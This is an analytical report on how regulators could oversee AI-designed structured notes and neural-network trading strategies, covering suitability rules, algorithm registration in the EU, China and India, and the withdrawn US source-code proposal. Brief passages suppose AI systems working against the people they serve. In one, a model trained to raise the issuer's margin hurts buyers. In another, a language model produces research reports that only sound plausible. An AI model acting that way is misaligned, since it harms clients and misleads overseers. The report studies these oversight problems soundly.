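On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The communities certified it as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks.

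Nobody could have read a proof of that length in a day. Mathematicians can still rely on the result if they understand what it states and trust the checker, even if they don't yet know why it is true. An overseer could likewise rely on a proof that a venue's prices never depend on who the client is. Ignatovich and Passmore report that checking this for one simple exchange design meant analysing more than 400,000 cases.

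People still have to read the statement that the computer has proved. Szeider found that the Lean version of OpenAI's ETH result stated the intended result correctly, but with a weaker bound than the paper's main theorem. That bound was still strong enough to refute ETH, but a similar difference in a trading rule could matter more. For instance, a trading program proved never to place a single order above 50 contracts could still place a thousand orders of 50 contracts in a minute.

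Questions that depend only on a program are a partial exception to Brunnermeier's point that nobody can conclusively verify a claim to understanding. If a computer proves that no order can exceed 50 contracts, learning more about the program won't change that answer, so the overseer understands the strategy for that one question. But legibility also requires an explanation of why the strategy acts as it does, and the proof doesn't provide one.

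### Properties that are hard to state

The claim that a trading strategy makes a profit without manipulating the market cannot be stated as exactly as the Riemann hypothesis, whose truth does not depend on how anyone behaves. Whether a strategy makes a profit depends on future prices and other traders as well as on its own code. A computer could prove that the strategy is profitable in a particular model of the market, but someone would have to choose the model, and the proof would not show that the choice was right.

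Ignatovich and Passmore suggest that regulators could build a set of model strategies and venues and work out which limits would prevent a crash. In the long run, they want firms to give regulators formal models of their own systems. Even then, the models would have to stay accurate as the strategies learned from one another, and cover outcomes that break no rule about individual orders, such as the cartel-level profits of the Q-learning traders that had learned to trade less.

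Manipulation is difficult to define because it often depends on intent. Spoofing, for example, means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel before anyone can trade against them, to mislead others about supply or demand. An honest trader who changes their mind may send exactly the same orders. It isn't clear what would count as intent in a neural network, and Brunnermeier argues that people may be unable to specify an AI agent's objectives fully or to verify them from outside.

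A regulator could replace a test of intent with a rule that a computer can check, such as a ban on cancelling more than 95% of orders within a second. A program could then prove that a strategy obeys the ban. But honest market makers might break it because they constantly update their prices. A manipulator could also comply by cancelling 94% of orders within a second.

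## Matching products to the people who buy them

A product can pass a regulator's review and be accurately described but still be wrong for the person who buys it. The example note might be an acceptable risk for someone with plenty of other savings but disastrous for a retired couple living on their savings. Regulators in Europe, the United States and Australia make firms partly responsible for matching products to buyers, and some of their rules forbid firms from recommending products they do not understand.

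### Duties from the maker to the buyer

The EU's main rules are in the MiFID II directive, which has applied since January 2018. A product's maker must define a target market and consider how the product could turn out badly for those buyers. The staff who design it must have the expertise to understand its features and risks, and the firm that sells it must understand it too. If that firm gives advice, it must also judge whether the product suits each client's knowledge, finances, goals and ability to bear losses.

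A client who wants to buy a complex product without advice gets a lighter check, called an appropriateness test. The firm asks about the client's knowledge and experience and warns them if the product looks wrong for them, but the client can still buy it.

The United States has no general rule that makers must define a target market, so the broker who recommends a product is mainly responsible for matching it to the buyer. Since June 2020, Regulation Best Interest has governed brokers' recommendations to the public. According to eCFR's *Regulation best interest*, part of the government's online code of federal rules, a broker must use reasonable care to understand a product's potential risks, rewards and costs. The broker must also have good grounds for thinking that the product could serve some members of the public well and that it is right for the particular client.

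An older rule, *2111. Suitability*, still covers other clients. It comes from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokers under the SEC's supervision. A broker who recommends a product without understanding it violates the rule, even if the client makes money. An institution such as a pension fund can take over judging whether a product suits it, provided the broker reasonably believes the institution can assess the risks, but the broker must still understand the product.

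FINRA's guidance on complex products, *Regulatory Notice 12-03*, says that before a firm lets its brokers recommend one, it should ask what assumptions the product rests on, how sound they are, who should not buy it and whether something simpler would do the same job. The firm should also analyse how the product is likely to perform in a wide range of normal and extreme markets. Ideally, each broker should be able to draw the payoff as a diagram and split it into a bond and derivatives. For instance, a note that returns the buyer's capital plus 150% of any rise in an index is roughly a bond plus one and a half options that pay out when the index rises. FINRA adds that knowing the payoff is not enough to understand the risks, which also depend on how volatile the underlying assets are and how they move together.

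SEC staff say in the *Staff Bulletin* that an adviser who picks a product from the firm's approved list must still understand it personally.

The same FINRA guidance encourages firms to check that the customer can evaluate the risks of a complex product. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *FINRA issues guidance on the heightened supervision of complex products*, read this as suggesting that a product can never suit an investor who cannot understand it. But FINRA does not define "complex", and another law firm, Chapman and Cutler, objects that the label can keep good products from buyers. It says some brokers have used the label to exclude funds that limit investors' losses, while selling their own structured notes, which are more expensive and less transparent. Chapman and Cutler wants such funds exempted and suggests measuring risk instead of complexity. That would help a cautious buyer, but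 a product's measured risk can be low because the model is wrong, as happened with the triple-A tranches.

Australia puts more of the burden on the maker. Since October 2021, its design and distribution obligations have required the maker to write a target market determination, take reasonable steps to keep sales consistent with it, and review it regularly. The maker must explain how the product meets the likely needs of people in that market, which is hard to do honestly without knowing how the product behaves.

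The seller's duty in the EU and the US is the clearest requirement that somebody understand the product, whereas an appropriateness test examines only the client. In the US, even the broker's duty does not protect a customer who buys through a self-directed account without a recommendation, as the SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions on Regulation Best Interest* (2020) confirms.

### What brokers and advisers recommended

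These duties assume that a seller who understands a product will recommend it only to people it suits. Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) tested that assumption in *The Market for Financial Advice* by sending trained actors to financial advisers. The actors posed as clients who had been chasing funds with high recent returns, who held a lot of their employer's shares, or who had a well-diversified portfolio of cheap index funds. The visits took place in the Boston area, according to Washington Monthly's *Think twice about that financial advisor* (2012).

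The advisers generally failed to correct clients' mistakes. They encouraged clients to chase returns and pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even on clients whose cheap portfolios needed no improvement. Mullainathan and colleagues conclude that advisers often reinforce a client's biases when doing so is in the adviser's interest. Index funds are among the easiest investments to understand, so advisers who told clients to leave them probably didn't do so because they misunderstood the product. The study covers one area, and the visits date from 2008, according to ideas42's *Conflicts of interest in the investment industry*.

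The economist Mark Egan found an even clearer case in reverse convertibles, bonds that pay high interest but return less than the full investment if a share falls far enough. In *Brokers versus Retail Investors*, Egan (2019) reports that a cheap and an expensive version of an otherwise identical bond were often on sale at the same time, and that investors frequently bought the expensive one. Brokers typically earned twice the fee for selling it. In an earlier draft, *Brokers vs. Retail Investors*, Egan (2014) put the difference in fees at 1.12 percentage points and found that investors bought more of the expensive bonds.

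A broker can see that the cheaper of two identical bonds is the better buy without understanding derivatives. Egan's model suggests that aligning brokers' incentives with their clients' would raise clients' returns by 0.95 to 1.2 percentage points, according to a summary by Alpha Architect.

Some products should arguably have had no target market. Petra Vokata, a finance professor at Ohio State University, sent FINRA her study of more than 28,000 US structured products from 2006 to 2015 (*Comment on Effective Practices and Rule Enhancements of Complex Products*, 2022). All offered high interest in exchange for the risk of a loss if a share or an index fell. Vokata turned each product's written description into a payoff formula, estimated its fair value and calculated what it went on to pay. Fees built into the price averaged 6–7% a year, and the average return was negative.

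One of Vokata's examples resembles the example note but is tied to a single share. It lasted three months, paid interest at 11.5% a year and repaid the buyer in full unless JPMorgan's share price ever fell below 75% of its starting level. If it did, the buyer bore any loss on the share at the end. On her assumptions, the buyer could expect to earn less than 1% over the three months before a built-in charge of more than 5%, and to lose over 4% after it. An investor could have taken less risk and earned interest at 26.7% a year by combining two exchange-traded options with risk-free lending.

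Vokata ran the same comparison on 17,000 of the products. For 30–45% of them, a combination of at most two options would have paid the investor more whatever happened to the share price, even after trading costs. Because the options would have paid more in every case, the sales can't be defended by saying that buyers had unusual tastes or wanted to hedge some other risk. Vokata also found that brokers earned much higher commissions on these products than on the options that beat them. FINRA's suitability rule, with its express duty to understand, took effect in July 2012, but the products' fees were still high enough in 2015 to make their expected returns negative.

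Vokata's later paper, *Salient Attributes and Household Demand for Security Designs* (2024), explains how such products attract buyers. It compares two products that one bank issued on the same day and linked to the same share. The plain version paid 9.5% and protected the buyer against the first 20% of any fall in the share price, measured only at the end of the term. The other paid 18% and advertised protection against a fall of up to 35%, but the buyer lost all of that protection if the share ever fell further, even for a day. Suppose both products last one year, and the share drops 40% before recovering to finish 19% down. The first buyer gains 9.5%, while the second earns 18% interest but loses 19% of the capital, ending up 1% down.

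Extra conditions of this sort raised the advertised return by an average of 11 percentage points, but not the return buyers later earned. Vokata estimates that buyers overpaid by $1.6 billion over ten years because they gave too much weight to the advertised figures. The example note has such a condition in its 60% line. A search program that scored designs by how well they sold at a given margin would tend to keep adding these conditions, even though each one would be readable.

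US regulators have found problems with sales of structured notes for years. In 2011, InvestmentNews' *SEC blasts B-Ds over sales of reverse convertibles* reported that SEC examiners had visited 11 brokerage firms and found possibly unsuitable sales. In May 2026, FINRA announced a review of "worst-of" notes, whose payments depend on the worst-performing asset in a group. Brokers had put too much of some customers' money into such products, and some of those customers had lost a large part of their portfolios. The market for structured notes was worth $194 billion in 2024, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA puts structured product supervision under the microscope* (2026).

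FINRA's letter to firms, *Concentrations in Non-Principal Protected “Worst-of” Structured Notes* (2026), contains eight questions covering written procedures, sales limits, alerts, training, pay, conflicts of interest and what customers were told. FINRA asks whether brokers had to complete training before selling the notes, but it does not ask firms for evidence that the brokers understood the notes after the training.

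### Target markets and client quizzes in Australia

Between October 2024 and December 2025, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) reviewed 52 issuers of contracts for difference (CFDs) to check how target-market rules work in practice. A CFD pays the change in the price of an asset, such as a share or a currency, without the client owning it, and the client usually puts down only a fraction of the amount at stake. The formula is simple, but small price moves can wipe out the client's money. In the year to June 2024, 68% of retail clients lost money, and their net losses came to A$458 million, according to ASIC's *Risky business* (2026).

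Many firms had described their target markets badly. Some did not describe a suitable client's financial situation, and others wrote, without further explanation, that a characteristic "may or may not" place a client in the target market. One firm, FXCM, included people with only a medium appetite for risk until ASIC temporarily stopped its sales to retail clients. ASIC had already published two reports telling CFD firms how to do better, yet many had barely changed their documents since 2021. A few updated them only days before meeting ASIC.

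Firms also screened clients poorly. Most relied on a questionnaire about the client's circumstances, followed by a multiple-choice quiz on CFDs. ASIC tested these at 48 firms and found questions that were too easy, questions that asked clients to confirm they were in the target market, and prompts that encouraged people to change a wrong answer, which, as ASIC points out, doesn't change their circumstances. Some firms accepted clients who were clearly outside the target market, and many ignored information about income and savings that they had already collected for money-laundering checks.

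By January 2026, 39 firms had improved their target markets and 44 had improved their screening. Better quizzes drew on a larger pool of questions, asked clients to calculate a profit or loss, and usually allowed no more than two attempts. Over the previous year, ASIC secured refunds of more than A$39 million, mostly for breaches of separate limits on CFD trading. Firms' compliance has improved, but the loss figures predate most of these changes, so it's too early to tell whether clients are doing any better.

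ASIC's review describes an exotic CFD that one firm sold from November 2020 to November 2024. It resembled a barrier option, whose payout depends on whether a price crosses a set level, and 72% of its retail clients lost money. ASIC could not tell "who, if anyone" the product was appropriate for, though the law required the firm to identify those clients for the last three years of sales. The firm had stopped selling the product by the time the review began, and later refunded over A$1.3 million to 250 clients.

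Most firms did little or nothing to monitor how their clients fared after the sale. For AI-made products, this monitoring may matter more than the wording of the target market, because results can show that a product is bad even if nobody can explain why. ASIC noticed that 85% of retail clients who traded CFDs on options lost money, and thinks firms might have spotted the problem themselves if they had looked.

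### Stricter duties on advisers

If pay is a large part of the problem, a duty to put the client first, known as a fiduciary duty, might help more than a duty to understand the product. In *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, Egan, Ge and Tang (2022) studied variable annuities, which are retirement products that combine insurance with investment funds. Sales of the high-cost annuities fell after the US Department of Labor moved in 2016 to impose a fiduciary duty on brokers handling retirement accounts. *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* compares US states where brokers owe different duties, and finds that annuity buyers got better returns where the duty was stricter.

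A fiduciary duty does not remove every conflict of interest, though. In 2007 a US court ruling forced brokers to convert certain fee-based accounts into advisory accounts, which carry this duty. *The worst of both worlds* (Boyson, 2019) finds that the firms that became registered as both brokers and advisers as a result appear to charge retail clients more than independent advisers do. These firms also put clients into cheaper share classes of the same underperforming funds that they sold to brokerage customers.

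On balance, the evidence favours stricter duties, at least for annuities. But the gains came from selling products that cost less or paid more, and an adviser can compare fees without understanding how a product works. The gains are therefore weak evidence that a fiduciary duty would make advisers better at judging a trained model.

### Selling the example note

A broker recommending the example note to an American retail client could easily explain its fixed terms, including the 9% interest and the 60% line, and show what happens if one share falls by half. The weights are more difficult. The expected loss on $1,000 could be as little as $4 or as much as $244, depending on whether the model moves the weights away from fallen shares or towards them. A broker who doesn't know which figure is closer to the truth does not understand the note's potential risks, and so could not properly recommend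 it.

The broker would need to know how the final weights respond when one, two or all three shares fall sharply, including in conditions unlike those in the training data, but not how the neural network works inside. It would also need to know what the maker trained the model to achieve, since a model that had learned to raise the issuer's margin would tend to hurt the client, and whether the maker can retrain the model during the five years. Most of this information could come only from the maker, so a broker that took its duty seriously would refuse to sell the note until the maker provided it.

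A contract term could replace some of this knowledge, for example by requiring each weight to stay between 20% and 40%. The worst possible model could then put at most 40% on a single fallen share and 80% on two, and the expected loss would be about $119. With the best possible model, it would be about $71. A broker could describe that range fairly without knowing how the model chooses.

The broker would also have to consider alternatives. A note with fixed equal weights has an expected loss of $100 on the same assumptions and needs no model. If a good backtest is the only argument for the trained version, the simpler note is easier to justify.

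The US rules would still leave two problems. First, SEC staff expect each adviser to understand the product personally, but few advisers could test a neural network. They could learn the results of specialists' tests, and if they learned enough to question those results, this would be the kind of collective understanding that Brunnermeier allows. Second, a broker's duty under Regulation Best Interest generally applies only when the broker makes the recommendation. If the maker retrained the model a year later, the client would hold a different risk, but the broker would generally have no duty to reassess it. FINRA encourages firms to reassess complex products periodically, and Australian law requires makers to review their target markets, but if a model were retrained every month, a yearly review could miss eleven of the changes.

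### Strategies without customers

All of these duties apply only when there is a client. Regulation Best Interest, for example, protects a person who receives a recommendation and uses it mainly for personal, family or household purposes. If a firm put the example strategy into a fund and a broker recommended the fund's shares to the public, the broker would have to understand the strategy's risks. A strategy can also reach clients who automatically copy other people's trades, as 26,243 retail clients of Australian CFD firms did in the year to June 2024. ASIC is now looking at how the firms supervise the traders these clients copy.

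When a firm trades the example strategy with its own money, it makes no recommendation and has no target market to define or client to question. Suitability law therefore doesn't require the firm to understand the strategy, though it may have good commercial reasons to do so. The strategy can still cost other people money. In the simulations by Dou and colleagues, two learning traders that held back their trading made it more expensive for everyone else in the market to trade, though those investors had bought nothing from the traders' owners. A rule to protect them would have to apply to the algorithm itself or to the orders it sends.

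## Registering trading algorithms with an exchange or regulator

Registration can cover strategies that suitability law leaves out. A firm that trades only for itself still has to send its orders to an exchange, which can refuse orders from unregistered algorithms. If every order carries its algorithm's registration number, an exchange that receives thousands of strange orders can also identify the program that sent them and shut it off, even if nobody understands how the program works.

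Registration may also help an authority understand a strategy, depending on how much the authority sees. European regulators can ask a firm to describe its strategies, Chinese exchanges get a short report before trading starts, and Indian exchanges approve algorithms one by one. The CFTC, which regulates US futures markets, once proposed to inspect the code itself.

### Descriptions on request in the EU

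Under the EU's MiFID II directive, a firm must tell its national regulator that it trades by algorithm, but it does not have to file each strategy. The regulator may ask the firm to describe the nature of its strategies, the limits on its systems, its main risk controls and its tests. Exchanges must also be able to identify the algorithm behind an order, so a regulator that sees a suspicious burst of orders can ask about the program that sent it.

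The owner of the example strategy might write that it uses a neural network to forecast stock-index futures prices a few minutes ahead from recent prices and orders, and that it never holds more than 500 contracts. That description would stay accurate after every weekend's retraining, but it would fit a network that sells faster as prices fall as well as one that starts buying. A regulator could use it to sort firms by type or to prepare better questions, but not to predict what the strategy would do in a crash. In the EU, retraining would not prompt a new description, because a material change to an algorithm leads to new tests inside the firm, not to a filing.

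### Reports before trading in China

The China Securities Regulatory Commission drafted rules on programme (computerised) trading in October 2015, after that summer's stock-market crash, but never brought them into force. Its current rules took effect in October 2024 for securities and October 2025 for futures, according to *China's New Regulations on Programme Trading*, a guide by the Shanghai lawyer Melody Yang (2026). Since January 2026, their reporting duty has also covered foreign investors who buy mainland shares through Hong Kong.

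The principle is "report first, trade later". According to an article on the website of the legal directory Chambers, investors using the Hong Kong route must report largely what the domestic rules require. This includes their capital and borrowing, the type and main content of their strategy, how they execute trades, the maximum number of orders and cancellations they will send per second and per day, and the name, version number and developer of their software. An account that reaches 300 orders and cancellations in a second, or 20,000 in a day, counts as high-frequency, and its owner must also provide the server's location, test reports and a plan for breakdowns.

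If the example strategy traded Chinese shares, its owner would have to report it, because a computer decides what to buy or sell, how much, at what price and when. At one order every three seconds, it would send 4,800 orders in China's four-hour trading day, well below the level at which the exchange would ask for test reports. The strategy was built for futures, though, where its owner might not have to report it at all. According to Yang, futures trading currently counts as programme trading if there are at least ten bursts in a day, each of ten or more orders within one second. This definition covers fast programs, but slow ones can be just as hard to understand.

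According to Chambers, investors must also report changes in the type of their main strategy, their maximum order rate, their source of borrowed money and the information about their trading system, as well as large changes in capital or borrowing. Retraining the network would not change the type of strategy. It might change the system information if the owner gave each new network its own version number, but the exchange would then learn only that the version number had changed.

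The report also comes after the change. Yang gives a deadline of five trading days for shares and 30 for futures, while Chambers says that clients using the Hong Kong route must report within the first five trading days of the following month. Thirty trading days is about six weeks, so a network retrained every weekend could change about six times before a report on the first change was due.

The most promising part of the Chinese system is that the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges regularly compare investors' trading with the strategies and order rates they reported, and can seek sanctions if the two don't match. This makes a false description risky if it is specific enough for trading records to contradict. If a fund reports that it holds shares for weeks and then sells them within minutes, the exchange can see the mismatch. But hardly any pattern of orders would contradict a report that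 a machine-learning model trades on short-term price signals.

### India's white boxes and black boxes

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) issued its first broad guidelines on algorithmic trading in 2012. That year, the National Stock Exchange of India also required its prior approval for any change to an approved algorithm. In 2025, SEBI extended the system to retail investors' algorithms in *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading*, a circular to exchanges and brokers.

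A company that wants to sell algorithms to retail investors must first get on an exchange's list of providers. A broker then checks the company and asks the exchange to approve each algorithm. The exchange tests the algorithm and gives it an identifier that all its orders must carry. It also monitors the algorithm and can halt its orders with a kill switch. According to NSE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, providers' algorithms must run on the broker's servers, which keeps the broker in control of risk checks. C4S Courses' *NSE Issues Rulebook for Retail Algo Trading*, a training company's summary, gives processing times of 30 working days to list a provider and 10 to register an algorithm.

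SEBI classes an algorithm as a white box if its logic is disclosed and the user could replicate it, and as a black box if the user doesn't know the logic and can't replicate it. The provider of a black box must register with SEBI as a research analyst, keep a detailed research report on each algorithm, and register the algorithm again if its logic changes. An analyst who wants to offer a black box has to become a listed provider, because NSE does not allow one provider to host several outside analysts' algorithms.

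These categories depend on what the user knows, not on whether anyone understands the strategy. A rule that buys whenever today's price is above its 50-day average is a black box if the provider keeps it secret, even though the provider understands it completely. A neural network with all its weights published would be hard to classify. Anyone could replicate its trades, but SEBI also expects users of a white box to be able to understand its rules.

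Of the requirements in these regimes, the research report comes closest to a written explanation by a named, accountable person. But SEBI's circular does not specify what the report must contain, and the provider only has to confirm to the exchange that it has one. A report full of backtests might satisfy the rule without explaining why the strategy makes money. The report may be most useful later, if the strategy fails and SEBI asks to see what the analyst knew.

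Investors who write their own algorithms need to register them only if they place more than ten orders per second. They may share a registered algorithm with close family but nobody else. A member of the public who built the example strategy at home could run it without registering, because it trades only every few seconds. The orders would still carry a standard tag marking them as algorithmic, but the exchange would know nothing about the neural network behind them.

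### Delays and changes since 2025

SEBI planned to start the new system on 1 August 2025, then moved the date to 1 October after brokers and vendors asked for more time. Most brokers still weren't ready, so SEBI (2025) let the prepared ones begin in October and set deadlines for the rest. Those brokers each had to apply to register at least one strategy by 31 October, complete the registration of a few by 30 November and join a mock trading session by 3 January 2026. Brokers that missed these deadlines could not take on new retail clients for this kind of trading from 5 January. The rules have applied to every broker since 1 April 2026.

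The deadlines measured compliance by broker, so each broker had to register only a handful of strategies to meet them. Exchange notices show individual providers joining the list. For example, NSE's *Algo Provider* (2025) provisionally admitted Neutrino Trading for white-box algorithms. The notices don't show how many algorithms the exchanges have approved or refused.

In a consultation paper reproduced in TaxGuru's *SEBI Seeks Public Comments to Simplify Trading Software and Technology Regulations* (2026), SEBI proposes that exchanges publish their reports on algorithmic trading instead of sending them to SEBI. Publishing these reports may provide better figures on turnover, algorithms' share of trading, complaints and action against algorithms that malfunctioned. SEBI also proposes to put every approved algorithm through mock trading, whether or not it has changed. NSE holds mock sessions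 monthly, so they would test about 12 of the example strategy's 52 versions a year.

NSE has already tightened the exemption for home-made algorithms. On 20 November 2026 it told brokers and providers that only investors who program their own algorithms may now have access through a fixed internet address, according to the Gujarati outlet Akila News' *શેરબજારમાં અલ્ગો ટ્રેડિંગના નિયમો બદલાયા* (2026). NSE presumably wanted to stop vendors' ready-made algorithms from entering the market as their customers' own work.

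None of these rules was written specifically for AI, but SEBI is preparing separate guidelines on AI in the capital markets, according to Business Today's *SEBI's AI rules* (2026). Moneycontrol Hindi's *SEBI AI Guidelines* (2026) reports that they will cover firms' accountability, disclosure of AI use and human oversight of important decisions.

### The US dispute over source code

A regulator that distrusts a firm's description of its algorithm could ask for the code. On 17 December 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading, a set of rules for algorithmic traders on US futures exchanges. Firms would have had to keep a "source code repository" containing all the code they used in live trading, with a record of who made each important change, when and why. The agency could have inspected the code under its ordinary record-keeping rules, without a subpoena, a formal legal demand that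 the recipient can challenge.

The proposal followed the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share and index-futures prices plunged and recovered very quickly, and a 2012 coding error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. In its revised proposal, the CFTC (2016) said it wanted code available for investigating events like these. It had never intended to collect every firm's code routinely or keep it in a central store.

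Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, made the strongest case for access, arguing that regulators would otherwise face "the impossible task of reconstructing manipulative algorithms from market data alone". Order records show what a program did on a particular day, but many different programs could have sent the same orders. By reading ordinary code, an investigator can also see what the program would have done if prices had moved differently. For instance, a line that cancels a large buy order as soon as a small sell order goes through would be good evidence of spoofing.

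Trading firms objected that their code was valuable intellectual property. A competitor who obtained it could copy the strategy or trade ahead of it, and government computers might be easier to hack than the firms' own. Some argued that inspecting the code without a subpoena would violate the US Constitution. Others doubted that the CFTC had the staff to understand it. Many firms could not have handed over the code anyway, because they licensed their software from companies that kept the code secret.

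In November 2016 the CFTC revised the plan to cover about 120 firms. Some commenters had estimated that the original version would cover thousands. Staff would have been able to get code only through a subpoena or a "special call", and the commissioners would have had to approve either one. The special call was for market oversight, such as examining an unusual price move when the agency was not formally investigating a violation. Firms would have had to keep their code, records of changes and activity logs for five years. The CFTC added the logs because several commenters had pointed out that code alone might not be enough to show what had triggered a trade.

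One of the three commissioners, J. Christopher Giancarlo, voted against the revision. In his *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo Regarding Supplemental Notice* (2016), he pointed out that the CFTC could already obtain code by subpoena. A special call would also need a vote, so it would be no faster, but the code's owner would lose the chance to contest its scope, timing and manner. The proposal would not have stopped the oversight staff from passing the code to the enforcement staff, who would otherwise have needed a subpoena.

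Giancarlo also doubted that the code would be safe. Hackers had taken 21.5 million personnel records from another federal agency, and the CFTC's own servers had crashed in an attack a week before his statement. He wanted the rule to require staff to read code only at the owner's premises or on computers without an internet connection, and to return it afterwards. The CFTC mentioned the first two safeguards as possibilities in its explanation but did not put them in the rule. His criticism was reasonable, and the agency could have met it without giving up access to the code.

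He also warned that if the CFTC could demand trading code, other agencies might demand the code behind phones, search engines and self-driving cars, and foreign governments would follow. He cited China's attempt to obtain US technology firms' code, which the US government had opposed. That attempt concerned technology for banks and was separate from China's 2015 draft on programme trading.

The CFTC voted three to two in 2020 to withdraw both versions, and said it would not pursue proposals to obtain code without a subpoena. In *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), Commissioner Brian Quintenz called the earlier plan "likely unconstitutional", though no court had ruled on it. Rostin Behnam, who voted against the withdrawal, argued that dislike of a few provisions did not justify discarding the rest. The agency instead proposed three short principles under which exchanges would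 decide how to prevent and contain disruptions.

The withdrawal also ended a much less contested plan to make firms keep old versions of their code. Even MFA, a trade association for hedge funds, had supported a duty to preserve code and track important changes, as long as there was no central repository. A subpoena is of little use if the firm has already overwritten the version that caused the trouble, which a firm that retrains its network every weekend could do within days.

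### What the code of a neural network shows

Suppose the example strategy's network takes 40 inputs, passes them through two layers of 256 units and produces one output. The live trading code could fit on a page. It would multiply the inputs by a table of numbers, replace any negative results with zero, repeat this with a second table, combine the results into one number, and buy if that number is positive or sell if it is negative. A reviewer could understand every line of this code without knowing what makes the network sell.

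The answer is in the tables, which contain 76,545 numbers for this small network. Retraining would change almost all of them without changing any code, so a record of who edited the program, when and why would show no edits.

The CFTC's 2016 definition of source code would probably have covered these numbers, because it included the parameters used to carry out the trading. Investigators with the numbers and a log of the network's inputs on the day of a crash could have replayed its decisions. They could then have changed one input at a time to see which mattered, which they could not do with order records alone. Five years of weekly versions would have been easy to store, because the 260 networks would contain about 20 million numbers in total, which fit on a memory stick.

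Such tests cover only the situations that someone thinks to try, as with the example note's weighting model. They would be more useful after a crash than before one, because investigators would then know which situation to examine.

The training code might be more informative for a human reader, because it contains the reward. If the reward counted profit but ignored the strategy's effect on prices, for instance, an investigator would have reason to look for trades that moved prices. The CFTC's first version covered only code used in live trading, and its second was unclear about training code, so a firm could have argued that it did not have to hand over its training code.

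Strategies that rely on an outside company's language model would raise the same problem as licensed trading software. Under the 2016 version, a firm using a vendor's system would have remained responsible for producing the vendor's code. A trading firm that rents access to a language model usually has no copy of the model's weights. It could provide its prompts and a log of the model's replies, but these might not be enough to reproduce a decision, as Tran and Yu found with models they used through OpenAI's online service.

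### Fifty-two registrations a year

The rules for any register of changing strategies have to define when a changed strategy counts as a new one. The table shows how each regime would probably treat the example strategy's weekend retraining if the regime's rules covered that strategy.

| Regime | What the authority gets | Effect of retraining |
|---|---|---|
| EU | A description of the firm's strategies, on request | No new filing |
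| China | Strategy type and main content, order rates and software details | No new report, unless the system information changes |
| India, black boxes | An application and confirmation that a research report exists | A new registration if the "logic" has changed |
| US, 2016 proposal (withdrawn) | Code, parameters and logs, by special call or subpoena | No filing, but the firm keeps the old version |

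It is unclear whether India requires a provider to register a black box again after retraining it. SEBI requires a new registration after "any change in the logic governing the algo", but its circular does not mention retraining. The "logic" could mean the network's design and training method, which stay the same when the network is retrained, or it could mean whatever turns prices into orders, which changes with every retraining. SEBI left it to the exchanges to specify when an algorithm needs new approval.

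Other wording in the Indian rules supports the stricter reading. Under the same circular, brokers must seek approval for "any modification or change" to an approved algorithm. According to the broker Kotak Neo's *NSE’s New Retail Algo Trading Rules*, changes to the "logic or behaviour" of an algorithm that a broker offers its clients need new approval. Retraining is meant to change an algorithm's behaviour.

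On the stricter reading, the example strategy would need 52 registrations a year, each with its own research report if a provider sold the strategy as a black box. An exchange with 200 such strategies would receive 10,400 applications a year. That is about 42 every working day, more than the number of structured products the Belgian regulator examined in any whole year from 2019 to 2022. If one person needed a day to review each network, the exchange would need at least 42 reviewers.

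Even with enough reviewers, timing would still be a problem for networks that are retrained weekly. If approval takes ten working days, a network trained on Saturday could start trading about two weeks later, when its owner would already have trained two newer ones. Each network would be out of date before its first trade, which would defeat much of the purpose of weekly retraining. The owner would probably retrain less often or try to persuade the exchange that retraining doesn't require a new approval.

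On the looser reading, the owner would register once and the exchange would never review the networks that trade after the first week. The exchange could instead approve the training procedure, including the data, the reward and the tests that each new network must pass, and require a new application only if one of these changed. That would bring the 10,400 applications back down to about 200. But the exchange would approve the procedure without knowing what strategies it would produce, so it would depend on the quality of the firm's own tests.

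A language model could also write the 10,400 research reports. The amount of paperwork would then no longer be an obstacle, but the exchange would have to judge whether each report accurately described the network or only sounded plausible.

### Evidence that registers work

Good evidence that registration catches more misconduct or improves prices is hard to find. The Indian and Chinese rules are recent, and the official documents mostly describe aims. The Shanghai Stock Exchange says in *SSE Issues Self-regulatory Rules to Promote Comprehensive Program Trading Oversight* that its rules will keep trading orderly and fair, and that the investors and institutions it consulted generally supported them. The exchange issued that statement before the rules took effect, so it had no results to report.

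Exchanges can also deal with some problems without knowing anyone's strategy. In September and October 2019, the number of messages in the market for Eurodollar futures, which are contracts on interest rates, rose sharply, and the volume of data increased tenfold, according to press reports cited in Behnam's dissent. The exchange raised its penalties for excessive messaging and started to disconnect repeat offenders. It had to know which firms were sending the messages, which a register of algorithms can help with, but it did not need to know the purpose of their programs.

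In India, some brokers began using the new system in October 2025 and others as late as April 2026. Researchers could measure its effect by comparing malfunctions, rejected orders and clients' complaints at the two groups over those six months. The early brokers were probably better run to begin with, so the comparison would have to account for how each group performed before October. It would show whether registration and tagging had reduced these problems overall, but measuring the effect of the research reports separately would require figures for black-box algorithms alone.

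## Testing and sign-off inside the trading firm

If an exchange approves only the procedure that trains a strategy, somebody else has to test each network the procedure produces. In the EU, that duty falls on the trading firm under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (RTS 6), which has applied since January 2018. The firm chooses most of the tests, runs them and authorises its own algorithm. No regulator has to examine the algorithm before it trades.

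### From development to live trading

Suppose a firm in Frankfurt has built the example strategy. Before using it, the firm needs a written method for developing and testing algorithms. The method must ensure that the algorithm follows the exchange's rules, keeps working in stressed markets, does not contribute to disorderly trading and "does not behave in an unintended manner".

The last requirement is harder to apply to a neural network than to a program that somebody wrote. A tester can compare what an ordinary program does with its design and treat any difference as a fault. But nobody designed the example strategy's decisions, and the only intention its owner recorded was the reward used in training. If the network sells heavily into a falling market because training rewarded that, the firm can call this unintended only if it wrote down beforehand what the network must not do.

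Conformance tests check that the algorithm and the exchange communicate correctly. An order to buy ten contracts must arrive as an order to buy ten contracts, and the algorithm must read the exchange's price data correctly. The tests don't assess whether the orders are sensible, so a network that makes terrible trading decisions can pass.

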